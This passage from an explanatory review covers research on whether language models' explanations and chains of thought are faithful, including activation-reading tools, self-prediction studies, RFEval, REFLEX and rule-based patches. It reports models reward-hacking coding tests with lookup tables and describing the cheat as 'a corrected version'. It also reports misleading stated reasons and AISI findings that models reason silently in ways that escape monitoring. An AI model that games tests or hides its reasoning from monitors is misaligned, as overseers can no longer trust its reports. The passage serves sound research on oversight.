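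The agent's report also lists causes it considers refuted, including that Gemma noticed the discrepancy but avoided pointing out a bug in order to stay helpful. Yet asking Gemma to look for bugs halved the rate of the mistake. The request may only have made the model check more carefully, but "refuted" is still a strong word for that result. The verdict is one model's interpretation of the measured 43%. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they score predictions only against the measured outcomes.

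### Labelling claims as true or false

Each investigation supplies up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out everything in between. They would therefore leave out the request to look for bugs, which produced a change of 44 points. The gap reduces the risk of mislabelling a claim by chance, since two batches of 30 responses to the same prompt can differ by up to about 25 points if the behaviour occurs half the time. The false claims are also plausible, because each concerns an edit that the agent chose to try.

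A weaker agent might find less interesting behaviour or test fewer ideas, but it would not make the labels less accurate, because they come from rerunning the model. An investigation costs about one to two dollars.

For the main tests, the researchers removed claims whose cause was vague, whose edit changed several things at once or whose effect they could not reproduce. This left 1,294 of Gemma's 4,433 claims. The main results therefore concern behaviour with a fairly clear cause, although they also held when the researchers included the removed claims.

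CHIVE can also expose a misleading chain of thought without a planted cue. Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list. When the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, about as often as expected from picking two shows at random.

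### Three tools that read a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Several tools turn these into something people can read, and Karvonen and colleagues used their claims to test three of them:

- **Activation oracles** are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- **Sparse autoencoders** break an activation down into a few components from a large fixed set. Each component has a label describing the text that it responds to.
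- **Natural language autoencoders** write a short description of an activation in ordinary English.

The test was a form of simulatability test, with the tools' output in place of an explanation. A predictor, normally Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim about it, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It then made the estimate again with up to five uses of one tool. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The table gives the results for Gemma's behaviour with three predictors.

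| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions worse. The tools did not help on Qwen3-8B either, with or without written reasoning. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool but could not produce an improvement.

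The tools did affect the predictors' verdicts. The natural language autoencoder changed Opus 4.8's verdict on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, usually to "this edit will have no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

Sometimes the tool gave useful information. For example, Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. The descriptions of Gemma's activations never mentioned the difference between models that can generate text and models that cannot, so the predictor correctly inferred that reminding Gemma that a chatbot has to reply in ordinary language would not change the recommendation.

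In other cases the tool misled the predictor. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a well-known one and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the predictor had slightly favoured the right answer.

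According to Karvonen and colleagues, the main problem is that the tools' output rarely includes explicit statements of cause and effect. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and what the edit changed, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could get from the conversation.

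### Hidden quirks and ordinary behaviour

The same kinds of tools have worked well in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and an investigator tries to discover it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such narrow training leaves conspicuous traces. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, the investigator can look for a concept that is active even though nobody has mentioned it. But the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, along with many things that have no effect. For example, a description of Gemma's activations could well mention max and min whether or not those names caused the mistake.

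A tool's success on planted quirks is therefore weak evidence that it can explain everyday behaviour. The new test also has limits. Its predictor could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. This rules out the interventions researchers normally use to establish causes. All three tools also read activations rather than the model's weights, where the missing causal information may lie. Nobody knows the best possible score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

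The test also covers only questions that can be answered by editing the prompt, and users wouldn't need the tools for those. People want the tools for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested. The researchers accept that their test is only a proxy for these harder cases. A tool that fails on the checkable questions gives people little reason to trust it on the harder ones, though it may still detect something that no edit to a prompt would reveal.

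### Descriptions that identify without explaining

Of the three tools, natural language autoencoders produce the text that most resembles an explanation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two modified copies of the model being studied. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the first copy when the second comes close, and the researchers measure success as

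1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the description was no help, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's plain-language account, explains that the company uses this standard because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description directly.

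Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that scoring descriptions by reconstruction tests the wrong thing. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the first claim to find the right activation. If the second claim were instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words shifted the reconstruction, regardless of whether the claim was true.

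An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly supports this. They removed individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did the most damage on average, so accuracy earns some reward. But false claims on a related subject, such as the wrong king from a dynasty the text mentions, also helped more than unrelated ones. All these claims were about the text the model had read, so the experiment did not test claims about what the model was doing with it.

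Šekrst and Geld compare this with tests that change the model's internal state. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and identified an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The test could have shown that the original feature did not represent the state, if that had been the case.

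Descriptions can be tested in a similar way. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a couplet about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as they intended about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that the description pointed to a state that affects the output, but note that the evidence for this came from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They want descriptions to separate the information that identifies a state from claims about its effects, and to label those claims as hypotheses until someone tests them.

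The CHIVE results fit their argument, since the descriptions there usually named the relevant things without connecting them. Such descriptions can still provide ideas. When early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led Anthropic's researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

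Karvonen and colleagues doubt that such ideas require a tool. They described this case and three others to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have made them easier to guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the tool has also helped agents find the root cause of misbehaviour in a deliberately misaligned model, but such tools tend to do well on models of that kind.

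Anthropic already uses this approach. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the company runs monitors in production based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Errors are acceptable if a monitor only picks out conversations for further checks, but an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused a loan needs a more reliable explanation.

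### Training a model to predict the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues also used the claims as training data. After a model gives a response, they show it a claim about that response, and it has to answer yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Claude Opus, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims from investigations it had run on itself. Self-investigation matters because the developer of the strongest available model would have no stronger model to investigate it with.

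They then tested both models on planted cues, which the training had not targeted. In every test case the model had given the answer that the cue favoured, and the question was whether it would have answered differently without the cue. It would have done so in half of the cases. Each cell in the table gives the share of real influences that a model reported, followed by the share of false alarms.

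| Model and cue | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, cues in exam questions | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cues in exam questions | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the small model almost always answered that the cue had mattered, and the large one seldom did. Training helped both to distinguish cases where the cue had mattered from cases where it hadn't, although the large model still missed most of the influence of users' opinions. Both also improved on claims from new investigations, including some based on simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. There they came within 0.03 of the score that Opus 4.8 achieved by reading the conversation.

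The skill carried over further than in Counterfactual Simulation Training, where practice with cues did not help with other kinds of question. But the task is easier, because each question names the edit and the model doesn't have to think of the cause. Anyone who can ask the question could also run the edit instead.

Training can also change the behaviour that a model is learning to predict. To prevent this, the researchers trained another version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty for changes to its ordinary responses. Its behaviour stayed almost the same, but its predictions were no better than those of the version trained without it.

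Explanations in the model's own words would be more useful, because they could reveal causes that nobody had thought to test, so Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two models to write full reports like the one on the misread function. The models were asked why they had given answers that agreed with a cue. Training raised the large model's accuracy in saying whether the cue was responsible from 59% to 68%, but did not improve the small model's. The small model learned to mention the user's opinion without learning to recognise when it mattered. After training, it blamed the opinion for 84% of the answers that depended on it and 82% of those that did not.

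On new investigations, explanations from the untrained models helped none of five simulators. After training, the models' explanations helped only the weakest and misled the strongest. The reports used in training cite results from real experiments, but a trained model writes its report without running any. Strong simulators also predict well from the conversation alone, so a bad explanation can hurt their predictions more. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped simulators, but mostly on questions about tables of facts. The CHIVE questions concern odd behaviour in messy conversations, which is probably harder to explain.

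### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

A model that predicts its own behaviour may have learned to do so from examples, as an outsider could, or it may have privileged access to information about itself. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that privileged access could justify using models to interpret themselves. Binder, Chua and colleagues devised the usual test for it in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts. If the first model then predicts its own behaviour on new questions better than the second does, it may be using information that the second lacks.

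Belinda Li and colleagues (*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*) and the CHIVE researchers used versions of this test, but their results conflict.

| Source | What the models had to predict | The model itself | Another model with the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of Llama 3.1 70B's response, such as its second letter | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
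| Binder and colleagues | The same for GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Li and colleagues | Whether and how Qwen3-8B's answer would change without a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change Qwen3-8B's behaviour | No advantage | No disadvantage (Llama 3.1 8B) |

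A shortage of training data does not seem to explain the advantage in the first two rows. The accuracy of GPT-4o's predictions of Llama levelled off at about 35%, however many examples it was trained on. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on Claude's responses. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although the training gave it no new facts about itself.

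They suggest that a model works out what it would answer and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict anything about longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a model can't compose a whole story internally before giving a one-word answer.

The same mechanism could explain Li and colleagues' result. Their model had to predict its own one-letter answer to an exam question with the hint removed, which it could do by answering the question afresh. To predict Qwen's answer, Llama would have to predict which questions Qwen gets wrong. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects more generally that a model may predict itself better than another model can simply because the two models differ, without any introspection.

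Another result from Li and colleagues suggests that the advantage comes from having similar internals, so a closely related model can have it too. They trained models to describe the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B, and a judge scored the descriptions out of 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2, and its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a conversion between its activations and those of Llama 3.1 8B.

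Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair of models as Li's team and found no advantage in either direction. They are unsure why. Privileged access may be fragile, or a model may need far more examples of such varied behaviour before any private information helps. The length of the responses may also matter, because the CHIVE claims concern how often something happens across many long responses, which a model could hardly work out in advance. Length explains the negative result for challenges such as "Are you sure?" less well, unless predicting two answers in a row is already too difficult.

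Models have also shown no privileged access on at least one simple question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2026 study by Song and colleagues in which models had to judge how randomly they were set to choose words. They judged their own setting no better than other models'.

The evidence for privileged access is therefore strongest where a model can silently produce a short answer and report on it. It is weakest for the causes of ordinary behaviour, which people most want explained. If the bank asked its model why it had refused an applicant, another capable model that read the same application might be just as likely to suggest the district as the reason.

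## Making the stated reasoning decide the answer

Training can make a model's explanations match its behaviour more often, but the stated reason can still differ from the one that produced the answer. A stricter approach is to build a system whose answers have to come from its stated reasons. If the bank's system could refuse a loan only by applying a rule it had written down, applicants could rely on the rule without anyone testing whether the system followed it. Some researchers try to achieve this by making the answer depend on the chain of thought. Others add a second program that works from the stated reasons and can overrule the model's answer.

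### Altering the reasoning to see whether the answer follows

Han and colleagues built RFEval, a set of 7,186 problems, to test how far models' answers depend on their written reasoning. The model first solves a problem normally. It then tries again, continuing from a flawed passage that the testers put at the start of its reasoning as though the model had written it. OpenAI's o3 wrote these passages, each with a subtle mistake that leads to a wrong answer.

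A model counts as faithful on a problem if it meets three conditions:

1. Its original output has stance consistency, so it supports one answer throughout or justifies any change of position.
2. Its output after the flawed passage also has stance consistency.
3. The reasoning has causal influence, which means that the continued reasoning or the final answer takes a different position from before.

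The researchers leave out problems where the flawed passage argues for the answer the model had already given, because nobody would expect a change.

Suppose the bank's model approved an applicant because their debts were low. The flawed passage contains a mistake in adding up the debts and an argument for refusal. The model could continue in several ways.

| What the model does next | Consistent stance | Change of position | Result |
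|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the mistake and refuses | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Reasons towards a refusal, then approves without comment | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
| Ignores the passage and approves | No | No | Unfaithful |
| Points out the mistake and approves | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

The last result follows from the definitions but is hard to defend, because a model that finds a planted mistake, says so and returns to its original answer seems to be doing what a reader would want.

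Across 12 open-weight models, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. Models were faithful on 70% of legal problems but only 28% of mathematical ones and 24% of programming ones. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to silent corrections. Models must correct a calculation mistake to reach the right answer, and they often leave the correction out of their stated reasoning, whereas a legal question may have several defensible answers. Open corrections may also have lowered the mathematics and programming scores, but most failures in the study came from inconsistent continuations.

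Larger models were not reliably more faithful. Qwen3-32B scored 73% and the 8-billion-parameter version 42%, but gpt-oss-120b scored 28% and the smaller gpt-oss model 32%. Accuracy also did not predict faithfulness once the researchers accounted for differences between models and tasks.

The training method seems to matter more. Adding reinforcement learning after finetuning lowered the score from 60% to 46% for one small model, MiMo, and from 61% to 51% for another, Olmo 3. Reinforcement learning without the finetuning left MiMo at 59%, the same as before any such training, so the combination may have caused the drop. Han and colleagues suggest that the usual rewards check the format and the final answer, not whether the reasoning leads to that answer. One published reward for reasoning steps gave inconsistent outputs a slightly higher average score than consistent ones, 0.67 compared with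 0.63.

Outsiders can't run this test on most commercial models because the providers don't let users edit the reasoning. When Han and colleagues put the flawed passage in an ordinary message instead, the models often treated it as the user's opinion.

### Training the answer to go through the reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat a model's output as a route from the prompt (P) through the chain of thought (C) to the answer (A). Reasoning is unfaithful if information also takes a shortcut straight from the prompt to the answer. They set three requirements:

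- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning alone tells an observer what the answer is.
- **Completeness:** once an observer has read the reasoning, the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

The definitions of sufficiency and completeness use entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −(sum of p × log₂ p over the possible answers)

Entropy is 0 bits if the answer is certain and 1 bit if two answers are equally likely. Suppose the bank's model writes the same paragraph about income for every applicant, but refuses the 90% who live in poor districts and approves the 10% who live in wealthy ones. Someone who reads only the paragraph can be 90% sure of a refusal, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Reading the application as well removes that uncertainty. The reasoning is therefore incomplete, because it omits 0.47 bits of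 information about the answer that the prompt contains.

In practice, Jia and colleagues mainly measure completeness and necessity by how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the model's internal representation of each word. They compare the prompt's share of that sensitivity with the reasoning's share. To validate the measures, they used questions on which a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so 54% of the time. In line with these rates, the sensitivity shares and the entropy measure both ranked Qwen as more faithful, but a measure based on hiding the reasoning from the model when it answers ranked DeepSeek higher. A comparison of only two models is weak evidence for any of the measures.

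For training, they start from ordinary reinforcement learning and change only how the training program adjusts the model's weights after each reward. They tried four ways of doing so:

- **Update mask.** The answer cannot draw directly on the prompt while the training program calculates the adjustment.
- **Gradient mask.** The answer can draw on the prompt as usual, but training does not strengthen that direct link.
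- **CoT gradient.** Only the part of the text that holds the reasoning contributes directly to the adjustment.
- **FACT.** The training program disturbs the model's representation of the prompt in a harmful direction, so that relying on the prompt directly pays off less.

These methods need no simulator or judge, unlike Hase and Potts's Counterfactual Simulation Training.

In one experiment, a small Gemma model solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to follow the guess, but its reasoning rarely contained the professor's number. All four methods made the number appear much more often. With the CoT gradient, the model also solved more of the problems the professor got wrong.

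A number in the reasoning might not affect the answer, so Jia and colleagues changed the number in either the prompt or the reasoning and measured the effect on the answer. After ordinary training, changing it in the prompt had the larger effect. With every other method except FACT, which did less well, changing it in the reasoning had about as large an effect or a larger one. This is good evidence that the reasoning had come to influence the answer, but a reader who sees the number in a calculation may not learn that it came from a professor.

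Another experiment rewarded models for repairing faulty programs so that the programs passed a set of visible tests. The models learned to cheat by writing a lookup table, a list of the right outputs for those particular tests. Their programs soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the models' reasoning almost never revealed the cheating. In one example, a model reasoned about error handling and a way to compare grids, then gave a lookup table as its answer.

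The CoT gradient, the update mask and FACT made the table appear in the reasoning far more often, while the gradient mask did not help. But in the same example, the reasoning under all three methods introduced the table as "a corrected version" of the program. A reader who understood the code would see the trick, but the description alone would not reveal it.

The effect also carried over to hints that were absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary mathematics problems and then tested it with wrong hints. The CoT gradient did not reduce accuracy or make the model follow wrong hints less often. But when the model followed a wrong hint, its reasoning contained some trace of the hint about 90% of the time. With ordinary training, such traces became rarer over time.

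These methods therefore expose shortcuts more reliably than they remove them. They also can't guarantee that the stated reasoning decides the answer, because they operate only during training. When someone uses the model, its answer can again draw directly on the prompt.

### Internal states that know more than the words

Even permanently blocking the answer's direct access to the prompt would not force the model to state its reasons. As an LLM writes each word, it uses the internal states it computed for earlier words, and those states can carry facts from the prompt that the text never mentions. An answer with no direct access to the application could still depend on the applicant's district, because the states computed for a paragraph about income could carry that information.

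Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) show in *Decodable but Not Faithful* how far a model's internal states can diverge from its written explanation. They trained small language models to read a short program, write an explanation of it and then label its properties, such as how its running time grows. A separate checking program supplied the correct labels. During training, an extra component predicted those labels from the model's internal states across the explanation, which pushed the model to store the labels in those states.

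The storage worked almost perfectly. The component scored 98.6%, compared with 28.6% without this training. But the explanations were false. One model correctly labelled the running time of selection sort, a method for putting a list in order, as growing with the square of the list's length. Its explanation was "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass", which describes a different program with a different running time. In a controlled rerun, only about 18% of the explanations stated the right running time, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three possibilities.

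Ananthula and Kumarappan increased the weight of the extra training by a factor of up to 10,000, but the explanations did not improve. The component was soon right every time, so it had no errors left to learn from, and its training had never scored the words of the explanations.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers had deliberately trained the models on explanations that belonged to other programs. It shows that storing the correct verdict in the model's states did nothing to correct the text, but not that a model trained on accurate explanations would write false ones.

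The states can also affect the answer. In an artificial task, replacing the states that accompanied an explanation changed the model's claim in 73% to 89% of cases with the extra training, compared with 31% without it. A test that alters only internal states could therefore show that an answer depends on the explanation, even though the words mislead the reader. Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that training has to reward the text itself, for example by having the checker score each claim the model writes.

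### Handing the reasons to a solver

Another way to make the written reasoning decide the answer is to have separate software compute the answer from it. *Lie to Me* describes an early method, Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into a symbolic form, such as a Python program, and a computer then solves it. The translation is a true account of how the system then reached the answer, but it does not show why the model translated the question as it did. Many questions also cannot be translated this way.

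Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, apply a similar idea to ordinary sentences. Their system, REFLEX, counts a statement as a model's belief if the model answers yes when asked whether it is true. For a multiple-choice question, it works as follows:

1. Turn each option into a statement.
2. Ask the model for other statements that would together imply it, then for statements that would imply those, and so on. Add the opposite of each statement.
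3. Ask the model whether each statement is true and whether each implication holds, and record its confidence.
4. Find the set of true and false labels that conflicts least with the model's answers.
5. Discard any implication that still conflicts with the labels, and answer from the rest.

The first three steps produce a belief graph, a network of statements joined by rules. In the fourth step, a solver adds up penalties for reversing beliefs and breaking rules. Each penalty equals the model's confidence in that belief or rule.

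One question was about what heating ice does. The model treated three statements as true: heating ice melts it, melting leaves a puddle, and these two facts together imply that heating ice leaves a puddle. Yet it treated the conclusion as false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its confidence was 0.9 that heating melts ice, 0.8 that melting leaves a puddle, 0.7 that the two facts imply the conclusion, and 0.3 that the conclusion is false. Each of the following changes would remove the conflict.

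| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Accept that heating ice leaves a puddle | 0.3 |
| Break the rule | 0.7 |
| Deny that melting leaves a puddle | 0.8 |
| Deny that heating melts ice | 0.9 |

Accepting the conclusion carries the smallest penalty, and combining several changes would only increase the penalty. So REFLEX answers that heating ice will leave a puddle, which is correct, and it can cite the two facts as its reasons. Real graphs are much larger, averaging more than 350 nodes per question.

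Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of science and general reasoning questions, using an 11-billion-parameter model that is now very old. They measured consistency within each graph as the share of rules whose conclusions the system accepted, counting only rules whose conditions it had also accepted.

| Question set | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
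|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, but accuracy hardly changed. The solver removes conflicts in the way that carries the lowest total penalty, which can be wrong. For example, the model correctly denied that river deltas could always provide fresh water. But it was also confident of two false claims, that a delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water, so the solver reversed the correct belief.

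The solver also cannot use a rule that the model did not generate. When asked which organ a human cannot survive losing, the system chose a lung over the liver because its graph lacked the rule that a person with two lungs can survive without one. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers and found that missing rules and uncorrected false beliefs each contributed to about 30% of them.

REFLEX's explanations are faithful to the system as a whole, because its answer comes from the statements in the graph. Kassner and colleagues make no claim about how the underlying model forms its beliefs. Suppose the bank's model supplies REFLEX with the belief that an applicant is unlikely to repay, and that this belief is based on the applicant's district. The graph may contain a sound argument from that belief to a refusal without mentioning the district.

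REFLEX also builds a new graph for every question. After the solver corrects a belief for one applicant, the uncorrected belief can reappear for the next. The reasons for each answer therefore agree with one another but may not predict later decisions. Kassner and colleagues suggest keeping a single graph across questions to make the system more consistent, but they did not test this.

### Turning past explanations into rules

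Dix and colleagues also describe how a system could implement their proposals for dealing with past explanations. If a new decision conflicts with an old explanation, the system could justify the decision by finding a training example that lies between the old case and the new one and has a different outcome from the one the explanation implies. That example would show where the explanation stops applying. Developers could also constrain the model itself by inventing examples close to an explained case, labelling them as the explanation implies, and training the model on them.

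In their strictest proposal, each explanation becomes a rule for a limited range of cases, which they call a patch:

1. When a new case arrives, look for a stored rule whose range includes it.
2. If there is one, apply it and give it as the explanation.
3. If there is none, let the model decide and explain its decision. Then store the explanation as a rule, with a range around that case.

Suppose three people apply to the bank in turn, and a rule covers anyone within 10,000 of the original applicant on the amount the explanation cites.

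| Applicant | Income | Debts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 24,000 | 2,000 | No rule exists yet. The model refuses because her income is below 30,000. |
| Bill | 40,000 | 20,000 | Ann's rule does not reach him. The model refuses because his debts are above 15,000. |
| Carla | 32,000 | 18,000 | Both rules cover her. The income rule approves, and the debt rule refuses. |

Ann's explanation becomes a rule for incomes between 14,000 and 34,000, and Bill's becomes a rule for debts between 10,000 and 30,000. The model gave only a reason to refuse Ann, but a rule that replaces the model must also cover people in that income range who earn more, so somebody had to add that they should get a loan.

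Two rules cover Carla's case, and the procedure does not settle which should decide it. Dix and colleagues note that the system would need either narrower ranges or a further rule for choosing between the two. They would want some adjustment even if both rules gave the same decision, because Carla would still have two different explanations for it.

The order of applications also matters. If Carla had applied first, no rule would have covered her and the model would have decided. Dix and colleagues mention an existing method, GLocalX, that builds rules for all possible inputs before the system sees any new cases. That would remove the dependence on order, but somebody would still have to reconcile the rules where they overlapped.

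**Deciding who is similar.** One measure of distance that Dix and colleagues suggest is

distance = sum of weight × (difference)² over all the facts in the application

The weights can come from the explanation, so that a fact counts more if the explanation relied on it. The choice of weights determines whether Carla gets a loan. In this example, incomes and debts are measured in units of 10,000, and a distance of up to 1 counts as similar. If only income counts, Carla's distance from Ann is 0.8², or 0.64, and Ann's rule covers her. If income and debts both have a weight of 1, the distance is 0.8² + 1.6², or 3.2, and Ann's rule no longer covers her. Her distance from Bill is then 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, so only his rule applies and the bank refuses her.

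If the weights come from the explanation, a false explanation also determines which people count as similar. Even if the model really refused Ann because of her district, people will still be counted as similar to her under a rule that ignores districts.

**Errors that become binding.** Once the bank applies Ann's rule, income decides the later cases it covers, so a reason that was false for Ann may become true for later applicants. This happens even if the reason is a bad one. Suppose the bank's real minimum was 20,000 and the model wrongly gave it as 30,000. The bank will then wrongly refuse everyone in Ann's range who earns between those amounts, and each explanation will accurately predict the next refusal. Ann herself gains nothing, since the model made her decision and her explanation may still be false.

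Switching to a better model would not correct the mistake if the bank kept the old rules. Dix and colleagues suggest keeping a rule unless new training examples fall close to it, but they warn that decisions could become unstable at the edges. Two almost identical applicants might get different answers because an old rule decided one case and the new model the other.

The procedure is a proposal, presented without experiments. It suits applications that consist of a few numbers, but most LLM explanations are not precise enough to run as rules.

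### Hard problems without written reasoning

Making a chain of thought decide the answer is easiest when the model can't reach the answer without it. Siegel and colleagues pointed out that capable models may not need written reasoning for easy tasks, and the range of such tasks is growing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

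One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The estimated limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

The trend will probably continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers (2026), found that models reason better without a chain of thought as their underlying ability to predict text improves. Developers pursue that improvement anyway because it makes models more capable in general.

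Tests that alter the reasoning become less informative as more reasoning has explanatory faithfulness without causal faithfulness. Making the reasoning decide the answer with methods such as the CoT gradient also becomes harder, because the shortcut from prompt to answer now works on more problems.

Unwritten reasoning is less of a problem for REFLEX and the patch procedure, because a separate program applies the stated reasons however the model arrived at them. But they still rely on the model for the beliefs in the graph and for the first decision of each kind. The more of that work a model can do without writing it down, the less its written reasoning has to show about why the bank refused Ann.
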